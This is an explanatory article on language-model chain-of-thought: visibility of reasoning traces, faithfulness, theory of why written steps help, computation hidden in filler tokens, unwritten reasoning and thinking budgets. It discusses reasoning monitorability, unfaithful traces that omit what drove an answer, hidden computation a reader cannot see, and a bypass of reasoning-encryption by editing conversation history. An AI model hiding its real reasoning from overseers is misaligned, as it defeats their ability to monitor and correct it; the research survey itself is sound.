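# What a Language Model's Visible Reasoning Reveals, and How Extra Thinking Changes Its Answers

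## What is a chain of thought, and who can read it?

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model generates before its final answer. For example, a model asked how long a train journey takes, given the timetable, may write out a subtraction, correct a mistake in it and check the result by addition before giving the duration. Since 2024 the leading AI companies have trained their models to write such text at length, which improves answers on hard problems. It is much harder to establish how far the text can be treated as a record of where the answer came from, though it looks like one.

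A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes in the user's question and everything written so far, then computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, which is added to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The model generates both its reasoning and its answer this way. Once it has written "17 × 6 = 102", the number 102 is part of the input, so later steps can use it without recalculating it.

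*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, is a stack of layers, and within the stack information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. Some reasoning can still stay inside the network unwritten, and researchers measure this by making a model answer immediately. People may also be unable to decode what is written, although models learn from so much human writing that they tend to use the text much as people would.

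At first, people got this text by asking for it. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions an earlier method, the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models write out intermediate computations, mostly for tasks involving programs. Users usually showed a model a few pairs of question and answer before the real question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues added a few lines of reasoning between each question and its answer. An example about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans, now also showed how to count them up. With eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a large Google model, set a new record on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had special training and a separate program for verifying answers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023)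 reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to get a model to reason, even without examples.

The next change was in training. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought. Roughly, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the final answers, and the training procedure makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. A model trained this way to think at length before answering is called a reasoning model. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) call DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a key pioneer. Its developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured traces that mixed languages. A preliminary round of training on written examples fixed these problems,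 and this two-stage recipe is now dominant.

When a user prompts an ordinary model to think aloud, its reasoning is output like any other, which developers train to look helpful and harmless. But when training rewards only the final answer, nobody grades the reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because the reasoning can then contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. They also see a risk, because nothing in this training rewards the model for keeping its reasoning readable.

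### One problem, three texts

Take an invented problem. A train leaves at 9:47 and arrives at 13:15; how long is the journey? The chain of thought recorded for one response, in full and unedited, is its reasoning trace, and here it might run like this:

> 9:47 to 13:15. 13 minus 9 is 4, 47 minus 15 is 32, so 4 hours 32. No wait, the arrival minutes are smaller, so the 32 comes off. 4 hours minus 32 minutes is 3 hours 28. Check: 9:47 plus 3 hours is 12:47, plus 28 is 13:15. Yes. Just give the duration.

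On most commercial services a user would see, at best, a reasoning summary, which is a shorter rewriting of the trace:

> I worked out the difference between the two times, then confirmed it by adding the duration back to the departure time.

And then the final answer:

> The journey takes 3 hours and 28 minutes.

The summary is accurate, but it leaves out the slip, so someone who reads only the summary can't tell that the model first got the subtraction wrong.

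A worked solution is different from the trace. If the user had asked for the working, the model might have explained that three hours after 9:47 is 12:47, and another 28 minutes makes it 13:15. This explains the answer better than the trace does, but it is a worse record of how the model reached it. The model wrote it for a reader after it already had the answer, and presented its check as the derivation.

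Mechanically, a trace differs very little from an answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher, in *What Is Reasoning* (2026), illustrates this with gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The model generates a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, then its reasoning, then a marker that opens a "final" channel, then its answer. A simple program sends the two parts to different places. The model learns in training to keep its reasoning out of the answer, but it can fail to do so. Ronacher has seen older models, with thinking switched off, put their reasoning into the commands they sent to a computer's terminal.

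The word-pieces of a trace are called thinking tokens, and their number is the usual measure of how long a model thought. OpenAI says its current models use from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. A thinking budget controls the amount, either as a cap in tokens or as an effort setting. Google lets developers set a budget of 128 to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI offers named levels that run up to "max". These controls are approximate. Google warns that a model may overshoot or undershoot its budget, and in gpt-oss, according to Ronacher, the effort setting is just a line in the instructions, such as "Reasoning: low", that the model has learned to respond to. A higher setting can also cause overthinking, in which a model continues after further thinking has stopped helping, and the extra tokens are wasted or even lower accuracy.

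### Who can read the trace

A reader may see the full trace, a summary of it, or only the answer. In late 2026, this depends mostly on whether the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, or runs only on its developer's servers. The table shows what people who build software on these models can see.

| Models | Most that a reader can get | What arrives by default |
|---|---|---|
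| OpenAI's hosted models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra | Summary | Answer only |
| Anthropic's Claude models, such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Summary | Answer only on recent models |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | Summary | Answer only |
| Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss | Full trace | Full trace |

All three companies charge for every thinking token, including the ones they don't show. They can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's software can send back with the next message so the model can continue from it. OpenAI provides a summary only on request, and may first require the customer to verify its organization. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, says that a different model writes the summaries and that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Claude may refuse if a user tries to get around this by asking it to write out its internal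 reasoning in the answer. Google's summaries are also optional, and its *Gemini thinking* says they can be empty, for example when the model did too little reasoning to summarize.

Anthropic's earlier guide, *Extended thinking*, describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 as returning its full thinking. For the Claude 4 models that followed, the company switched to summaries but invited customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team.

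Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can read all of its reasoning, which is why researchers so often work with these models. If another company runs the model, that company decides who can read the reasoning. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, states in its guide *Reasoning Tokens* that most of them make the reasoning available. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared how people respond to traces and to summaries. They took real traces from DeepSeek-R1 and had another model summarize them, to imitate what customers of closed services see.

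When OpenAI launched o1, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought as reasons for withholding the model's traces. OpenAI argued that a trace is useful for catching bad intentions only if the model can write anything in it, so the company could not train the trace to follow its policies. Without that training, a trace may contain things the company doesn't want to show customers. Simon Willison quoted these reasons in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* and objected, as a developer, to no longer being able to see how a model had handled a prompt.

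The concern about competitive advantage has since become known more specifically as distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives this as the reason for encrypting Claude's reasoning. The company argues that a model trained this way can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. Users could still get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation, so Anthropic now rejects such edits on its newest models. It adds that reasoning can contain private information, which matters when somebody shares or leaks a transcript. OpenAI's current guide mentions distillation more narrowly, to explain why the company discards stored reasoning when a customer switches to another family of models mid-conversation. Google's guide gives no reason.

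Korbak and colleagues point out that if users could see every trace, they could report problems, but developers would also come under pressure to train traces to look safe, which would make the traces poorer evidence. They don't recommend either showing or hiding traces. That seems fair, though the argument companies now make in writing is about distillation, and it coincides with their commercial interest. Whatever the motive, customers of leading closed models read one model's paraphrase of another model's text. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers who can't see the original have no ordinary way to check.

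### Right, sound and faithful

Even a reader with the full trace can easily confuse three questions: whether the answer is right, whether the written argument is sound, and whether the trace is faithful. Soundness concerns only the argument as written, regardless of the process that produced it. Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reflects what led the model to its answer.

Suppose a user asks whether 2,027 is prime and mentions that their teacher thinks it is. In its trace, the model divides 2,027 by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, finds a remainder each time, and concludes that the number is prime.

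The answer is right, but the argument is unsound because it stops dividing at 13. The square root of 2,027 is just over 45, so the model has to test every prime up to 43. The same six divisions would also find no factor of 2,021, which is 43 × 47. If someone deletes the remark about the teacher, runs the question many times, and finds that the model now usually answers "not prime", then the remark was a large part of why the model answered "prime", and a trace that never mentions it is unfaithful.

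The soundness of the argument and the faithfulness of the trace can change separately. If the model continues its divisions through 43 but the teacher's remark still decides the answer, the argument becomes sound while the trace stays unfaithful. Suppose instead that the model does only the six divisions, and that tampering with them changes the answer but deleting the remark does not. The trace is then faithful in the respect that matters here, because it shows a bad argument that the model really relied on. The same argument would have led it to a wrong answer for 2,021. A sound argument from true premises cannot end in a false conclusion, so when a wrong answer follows a sound trace, the model has given an answer other than the one it argued for.

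Faithfulness is the hardest of these to define. Hu and colleagues describe a trace as unfaithful when the written text diverges from the network's internal computation, but a trace can also omit things without misstating anything, and Korbak and colleagues regard all traces as incomplete to some extent. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on o1 that traces "may not be fully legible and faithful in the future or even now". Palod and colleagues object to the common practice of treating a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. In their experiment, traces made people more likely to accept answers, including wrong ones.

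The three questions also need different kinds of evidence. An answer key shows whether the answer is right. A person can assess soundness by reading the reasoning, and so can a judge model, a language model that researchers use to assess another model's reasoning or answer. Reading alone cannot establish faithfulness, so researchers run experiments. In a hint test, they put a cue to an answer in the prompt, like the teacher's remark, and check whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. They also experiment on the trace itself. In truncation, they stop the trace partway and make the model answer immediately. In resampling, they let the model continue many times from the same point to see how often it reaches a given answer. Both methods require the real trace. A hint test can use a summary, but if the summary doesn't mention the cue, an outsider can't tell whether the model or the summarizer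 left it out.

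## Why does writing out steps help, and what can a model work out without them?

A transformer does a fixed amount of sequential work for each token it generates. The open-weight model DeepSeek V3, for example, has about 60 layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. One pass through the network is therefore limited to about 60 layers of sequential work, however hard the question is. A longer question gives the model more tokens to process in parallel, but each token still goes through the same number of layers.

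Written steps get around the limit because each result the model writes down goes back in at the first layer. A model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can do roughly 6,000 layers of computation in sequence, if each token carries forward something that later tokens use.

### An example: tracking swaps

Suppose five boxes, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps them two at a time. What is the final order?

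| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| 3 and 5 | E C A B D |

Each line depends only on the line above it and one swap, so a network of modest depth can compute it easily. A list of 600 swaps needs 600 lines, but each line is no harder to compute than in a shorter list.

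A model that has to answer immediately can't work through a long list of swaps one at a time, because it would run out of layers. It could instead combine neighboring pairs of swaps in parallel, turning each pair into a single rearrangement, and then combine the results in the same way. Each round roughly halves the number of rearrangements left, so 6 swaps take 3 rounds and 1,000 swaps take 10. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

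Some versions of the problem have a shortcut. With two boxes, for example, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With five or more, there is probably no such shortcut. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the five-object problem is as hard as any in NC1, a class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. This is why theorists like permutation puzzles as a test of what a transformer can do without writing out steps.

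### The theorems and their assumptions

The formal results are about expressiveness, meaning whether any setting of a network's weights would solve a problem at every input length. They don't cover whether training would find those weights. Theorists prove limits by comparing transformers to circuits, since a network with a fixed number of layers behaves much like a circuit of fixed depth. The class AC0 contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. TC0 also allows gates that take a majority vote of their inputs, which makes counting possible.

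William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in earlier work that a transformer answering immediately can't solve any problem outside the class TC0, assuming that the precision of its internal numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. Their paper *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that how much written steps help depends on how many the model may write. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input, and the network normalizes its internal values in a slightly modified way, the transformer can follow any process that has a fixed number of possible states. Reordering the five boxes is such a process, with 120 possible orders. With polynomially many steps, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result, the model can solve exactly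 the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that a transformer of bounded depth can't evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations without writing out steps, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. They also constructed transformers of constant size that do both tasks by writing out derivations in ordinary mathematical notation.

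*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) gives the tightest limit, assuming that each internal number has a fixed number of bits, however long the input. Such a transformer can solve only problems in AC0 when it answers immediately. If it writes T steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, roughly because each step can record the output of one gate. In the paper's experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy at composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and computing the output of a circuit, especially in networks with few layers.

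The claim that a TC0 network can't track five boxes depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1, which these papers assume. The AC0 limit is more certain because it needs no conjecture. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long list contains an odd or even number of ones.

These theorems don't apply directly to short problems, because they concern inputs that grow without limit. A 60-layer network has more than enough layers for the ten rounds that 1,000 swaps would require, if training has produced weights that work this way. The proofs also don't require the steps to be readable by a person. They would still hold if a model wrote each arrangement of the boxes as an arbitrary symbol. The theory supports the claim that when a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers supply, intermediate results have to pass through the text in some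 form. This makes the argument of Korbak and colleagues that the text serves as working memory more precise, and limits it to problems of that kind.

### Replacing the steps with dots

Writing tokens also gives a model more computation before it answers, regardless of what the tokens mean. Each token gets its own pass through the model's layers, so 100 tokens add 100 passes. To measure the effect of this extra computation alone, researchers replace the chain of thought with filler, such as a row of dots.

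Filler dots add less computational power than written steps can. The dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they can't carry a result from the top layer at one position back to the bottom layer at the next. The network can use what lower layers computed at earlier dots when it processes later ones, but information still only moves up through the layers. Filler therefore allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps, and even with polynomially many dots a transformer stays within TC0.

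Early tests on commercial models found no benefit from filler. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did as well when they answered immediately as they did after a row of filler. If the extra length didn't help those models, whatever they gained from a chain of thought came from its content.

Pfau and colleagues wanted to know whether transformers are unable to use filler or just hadn't learned to. They trained a tiny model, with 34 million parameters and 4 layers, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the model has to decide whether it contains three strings whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With 12 strings there are 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. That suggests a method well suited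 to filler, in which each dot adds up one pair, the next layer checks whether a third string completes it, and the final token checks whether any dot found a match.

Half of the training examples had the pairwise sums written out, and the other half had dots in their place. On lists of 12 strings, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots. A model trained to answer without intermediate tokens reached 66%, which is close to guessing on this task, despite five times as many passes through the data. Both methods worked on lists of 6, so the dots helped only when the problem was too large for the model to answer immediately. To check whether the model used the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze the trained network, retrained only its last attention layer and gave it fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

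On a simpler puzzle, which involved matching pairs whose digits had been scrambled, accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler tokens and 95.1% with a chain of thought. Filler tokens, which have no useful content, therefore produced about 90% of the improvement that written steps did.

But the models needed specific training to use the dots. A model trained only on dots, without written sums, stayed at about 71% on lists of 14. Models also failed when each step in the written examples depended on the result of the last. They learned to use dots only from examples that split the problem into independent parts. Since human reasoning mostly proceeds step by step, Pfau and colleagues judged that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though nothing in the architecture ruled it out.

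### Newer models use filler without special training

By 2026 this had changed. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave filler to DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, neither of which had been trained to use it. They also tested Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, after inserting an empty block where its reasoning would go. The prompt contained a question, then filler made of dots, numbers or letters, then a request for the answer. It also included five examples in the same format.

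There were four kinds of question. One added a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. Another added two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. A third asked for a letter from a name the model had to work out, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The last gave a chain of equations with meaningless variable names: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? (The answer is 164, by way of da = 81.)

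| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | | |
| Two facts added | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Letter in an unstated name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | |
| Chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

The figures give accuracy without filler and then with it. The gains vary a lot. DeepSeek V3 nearly doubled its accuracy on the equations but gained only three percentage points on adding two facts. On that second task, counting filler turned 9% of the answers from wrong to right, so other answers must have gone from right to wrong. Qwen 3 480B, another large open-weight model, improved slightly on the letter questions and not at all on addition.

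Dots, numbers and letters helped about equally, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question had no effect. This makes sense if the model uses the extra positions to process the question, since each token has access only to the text before it. The model can also write the filler itself. When Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples, it wrote the filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% when it wrote 25 dots and to 46% when it counted to 25.

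Because these models are open-weight, the researchers could examine their internal states. They used the logit lens, which takes the state at some layer and applies the step that normally turns the final state into a prediction of the next token. This gives a rough reading of which words or numbers the state represents. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing, which means it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

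A reading like this could pick up a by-product that plays no part in the answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues ran the model on two questions that differed in one fact, and copied the stored internal state at the dots from one run into the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the question the state was copied from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible tokens, but the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases. The state at the dots influences the answer but doesn't fully determine it, at least when nothing else in the network changes.

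The researchers then tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They collected the tokens that the logit lens turned up most strongly across the dots and gave the top 50 to a judge model, which guessed what the other model had been working on. The better of two judges included the right values in its top two guesses 82–94% of the time, but it relied heavily on context. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two numerical facts, the judge identified both numbers in 82% of cases. This fell to 36% when the researchers left only numbers in the list, because that removed the names of chemical elements. The researchers also chose tasks whose hidden steps are single numbers or names, which are the easiest to find this way.

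### What filler does and doesn't imply about ordinary reasoning

The experiments show that a modern model can do useful computation at tokens whose content is unrelated to it. The same could happen in an ordinary trace. The text of a sentence such as "Let me think about this carefully" adds nothing to a calculation, but its tokens give the model about seven more passes through its layers. Someone reading the trace can't see what the network computed in those passes.

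In an ordinary trace, the model chooses each token based on what it has computed, and that token then feeds into the next step. A dot can't carry a result forward this way, so the results with dots don't show that ordinary traces are mostly filler. Brauer and colleagues found signs of this difference when they compared dots with written steps on the chain of equations. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the filler from lower layers to higher ones, in the same order as when the model answered in a single pass. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The model seemed to spread one pass across the dots, but to do a sequence of separate calculations when it wrote out the steps. This pattern is what the theory would predict, but it comes from a visual comparison on one task in one model, and the researchers don't claim it proves that the two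 use different algorithms.

The filler results also suggest a better control for experiments. If a model does better with a chain of thought than without one, the improvement could come from the content of the chain or from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Comparing the chain of thought with filler of the same length separates the two, since any gain that filler can't reproduce depends on the content.

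### Training on the wrong reasoning

Even when the tokens matter, they may not mean what they appear to mean. Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) by training transformers to find paths through mazes. For each maze, the training text gave a trace of the steps taken by A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, followed by the path itself. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step of a trace, which nobody can do reliably with reasoning in English.

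Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained on the paths alone. But the models trained on traces often found a correct path after writing an invalid trace, so a valid trace wasn't necessary for success. The team then paired each maze with the trace from a different maze, so the steps had the right form but described the wrong problem. Models trained on these mismatched traces found paths about as well as those trained on correct ones, and in some cases did better on unfamiliar types of maze.

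This result suggests that the trace helps for some reason other than the model following the argument in it. The tokens might allow the model to do more computation, or act as a kind of prompt that makes a good answer more likely. The model might also use them as a code that means something different to it than to a reader. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The maze result applies only partly to a model like DeepSeek-R1. The maze models were small, learned one narrow task, had never seen ordinary language, and imitated traces supplied to them. A large language model first trains on an enormous amount of human writing, in which "so x = 81" is generally followed by text that treats x as 81, and reinforcement learning then trains it on traces it wrote itself. It is therefore much more likely to use the words in their usual sense. The maze result is still good evidence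 that training on traces can improve a model's answers without teaching it to reason as the traces do. But it is weak evidence about whether a particular step in a particular English trace did what it seems to do, and finding that out requires experiments on the trace itself.

### Measuring unwritten reasoning

Researchers usually measure unwritten reasoning by the share of immediate answers that are right. Getting a reasoning model to answer immediately takes some care, because it has learned to think first. With an open-weight model, researchers can insert an empty reasoning block, as Brauer and colleagues did, so that the model generates the answer next. With a hosted model, they have to turn thinking off where the service allows it, ask for the answer alone, show examples of bare answers, and discard any response in which the model starts to explain itself.

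Memorized answers are a bigger problem than models disobeying instructions. If a model has seen a problem and its solution during training, it can give the answer without any reasoning, written or unwritten. A success rate that hardly changes with difficulty is one warning sign, since a model that is solving the problems should fail more often on hard ones. Chains of equations with random numbers, like those in the table above, largely avoid memorization, but they test a narrower skill than competition mathematics does.

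Percentages also depend on the choice of problems, which makes it hard to compare models tested years apart. An alternative is to measure difficulty by the time a person would need. Researchers estimate this time for each problem, then find the hardest problems the model can reliably solve when it answers at once.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used a scale of this kind in its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems solved by the models tested earlier would take about 6 minutes. These figures come from a Chinese news article on the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). For comparison, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination gives students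 three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each.

Both numbers are estimates of difficulty, as 凤凰网科技 points out, and they would change with a different estimator or threshold for success. But the gap is nearly sevenfold, so it probably reflects a real change. It also fits with OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which links better unwritten reasoning to improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

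How long a problem takes a person doesn't tell us how many steps have to happen in order, so we can't conclude that GPT-6 Astra can do 40 minutes' worth of any reasoning in its head. A student may spend half an hour on a competition problem looking for the right idea and then need only a few lines to finish. A network trained on a great deal of mathematics might find the idea immediately, or pursue several in parallel, and have enough layers left for those few lines. Tracking 600 swaps at four seconds each would also take a person 40 minutes, but it requires no ideas, only steps done in order. For that task, the theory predicts that immediate answers will fail as the list grows, however much mathematics the network has learned.

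How to interpret a trace depends largely on whether the model needed it. If a model can usually solve a problem immediately, it may have had the answer before it wrote the first line, and the steps may only present that answer. If it nearly always fails without written steps, and filler of the same length doesn't help, the content of the trace must be contributing something. As models get better at reasoning without writing, they need the trace for fewer problems. Competition problems of moderate difficulty, which researchers have often used to study reasoning, are among the first that models can solve without one.

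## How does accuracy change as a model thinks longer?

Thinking greatly raises accuracy on hard problems. Most of the gain usually comes early in the trace, and on some tasks later thinking lowers accuracy. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The models solved 13% of the problems when they answered immediately and 67% after thinking in full.

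Researchers study the effect of length in three ways. They sort a model's responses by length, give the model different thinking budgets, or cut a single trace at many points and make the model answer at each one. The same model can appear to become much less accurate with length under one method and stay about as accurate under another.

### Sorting responses by length

The simplest way to study how longer thinking affects accuracy is to check whether a model's longer responses are wrong more often. They usually are, but this doesn't show that length causes errors, because models also write more on hard questions. Suppose a model writes about 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and about 10,000 on hard questions and gets 60% right. Its long responses are less accurate than its short ones, even if it would have solved almost none of the hard questions in 1,000 tokens.

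Comparing several responses to the same question controls for difficulty, but another confounder remains. In one attempt, the model may take a wrong turn and get stuck, which makes it both write more and fail. A commenter raised this objection under *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a LessWrong forum post summarizing a study of tasks on which longer thinking lowers accuracy.

The length of a reasoning trace is an unreliable sign of how much work a problem needs. The survey by Hu and colleagues cites evidence that trace length often depends more on how closely a problem resembles the training data than on how much computation it requires. Another study in the survey found that models think longer as puzzles get harder, but think less on the hardest ones, even with plenty of budget left.

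Length can predict errors without causing them, so none of this matters to someone who only wants to choose the best of several answers. In *The Virtues of Brevity*, Dinardi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) had three models answer each of 400 AIME questions five times. They compared the accuracy of a single attempt with the accuracy of always taking the shortest response, the longest response, or the most common answer.

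| Model | Single attempt | Longest of five | Shortest of five | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 78.2% | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Grok-3-mini | 81.0% | 74.9% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.5% | 85.5% | 92.5% | 93.0% |

Choosing the shortest of five responses is almost as accurate as taking a majority vote, and it uses fewer tokens if the five run in parallel, because the user can stop the other four as soon as one finishes. For example, if the full responses would be 4,000, 6,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 14,000 tokens long, a vote takes 40,000 tokens, while stopping when the first one finishes takes 20,000 (4,000 for each response).

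Unlike a vote, taking the shortest response also works when no two answers are identical, as with computer programs, though it helped less there. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it improved DeepSeek-R1 by 2.7 percentage points and Qwen3-32B by 0.9, but made Grok-3-mini slightly worse.

Dinardi and colleagues think models keep writing when they are unsure. When a model solved a problem twice, the longer solution had a higher density of words such as "maybe" and "wait" in 58–68% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. One possible cause is that some reinforcement learning methods divide the penalty for a wrong answer by the length of the response, so a model heading for a wrong answer can reduce the penalty by writing more. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

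The result also doesn't mean that a model would do better if told to think less. The short responses came from attempts in which the model reached an answer quickly, and cutting off a long attempt wouldn't make the model reach its answer sooner.

### Setting the thinking budget

When researchers set the thinking budget, they can run the same questions at every setting. The budget then doesn't depend on how hard a question is or whether the model makes a mistake, so a difference in average accuracy between settings is caused by the setting. The cause may not be length alone, since an instruction to think harder can also change how the model approaches a problem. The model also usually writes a new trace at each setting, so the averages don't show whether it reached the right answer and then changed it.

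Outsiders can change the effort setting of leading closed models but can't read or cut the trace, so comparing effort settings is usually the only method available to them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings in September 2026. From the lowest setting to the highest, the model's output grew 11-fold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and its score on an index of many benchmarks rose from 58 to 66. Most of that gain came by the second-highest setting, where the model scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, compared with $3.76 at the highest.

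Extra thinking can improve scores much more on hard tasks than on an average over many benchmarks, because the average includes tasks that the model can already do at low effort. Digital Applied (2026) describes results from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series. On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard coding tasks, Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum. Extra thinking made little difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed near 5–6% at every setting.

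Thinking effort also has a large effect on professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5's ratings differed by 407 Elo points between effort settings on GDPval-AA, which tests how well models produce professional documents and other work. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated side would win about nine in ten comparisons with a gap that size. The model used about eight times as many tokens at maximum effort as at low effort.

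Maximum effort isn't always best. According to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, which has a model run a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort, not maximum. Fable 5.1 scores 43 at medium effort, 47 at high, 50 at extra high and 49 at maximum in a separate Artificial Analysis listing, which uses a different scale from the index above. The last difference is too small to count as a decline, but the gains have flattened by then.

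An effort setting also doesn't fix how long a model thinks. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it produced 1,998 tokens at low effort and 1,977 at medium, apparently without reasoning at either setting, and 2,612 at high. These counts include the answer, so they overstate the thinking. If accuracy is flat between two settings, the model may not have thought any longer at the higher one. A model can also think longer than a request needs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* gives easy requests that take too long as a reason to recalibrate the effort setting.

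With open-weight models, researchers can control the length more tightly. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used budget forcing. If the model would finish early, the software appends the word "Wait" to keep it going, and when the budget runs out, it inserts the marker that ends the reasoning. The share of AIME problems solved by a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 46.5% with 4,000, 53.8% with 8,000 and 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000.

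The final drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60, so it is weak evidence of anything beyond a plateau, though Zhou and colleagues treat it as overthinking. Their comparison by difficulty is more informative. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style math problems, accuracy peaked at about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and about 7,500 for the hardest.

More thinking also does little to help models answer questions that depend on knowing a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that accuracy on such questions can fall as models think longer. Such a decline is less surprising than one in mathematics would be, since a model usually can't derive a fact it never learned.

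### Tasks on which longer thinking lowers accuracy

The strongest evidence that longer thinking can reduce accuracy comes from tasks designed to produce that effect. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine reasoning models problems containing irrelevant or misleading material. They varied the reasoning budget through token limits, effort settings and phrases such as "think harder". In a separate test, they set no budget, took five responses to each question and ranked them by length. The commenter's objection applies to the comparison of ranked responses but not to the test that varied the budget.

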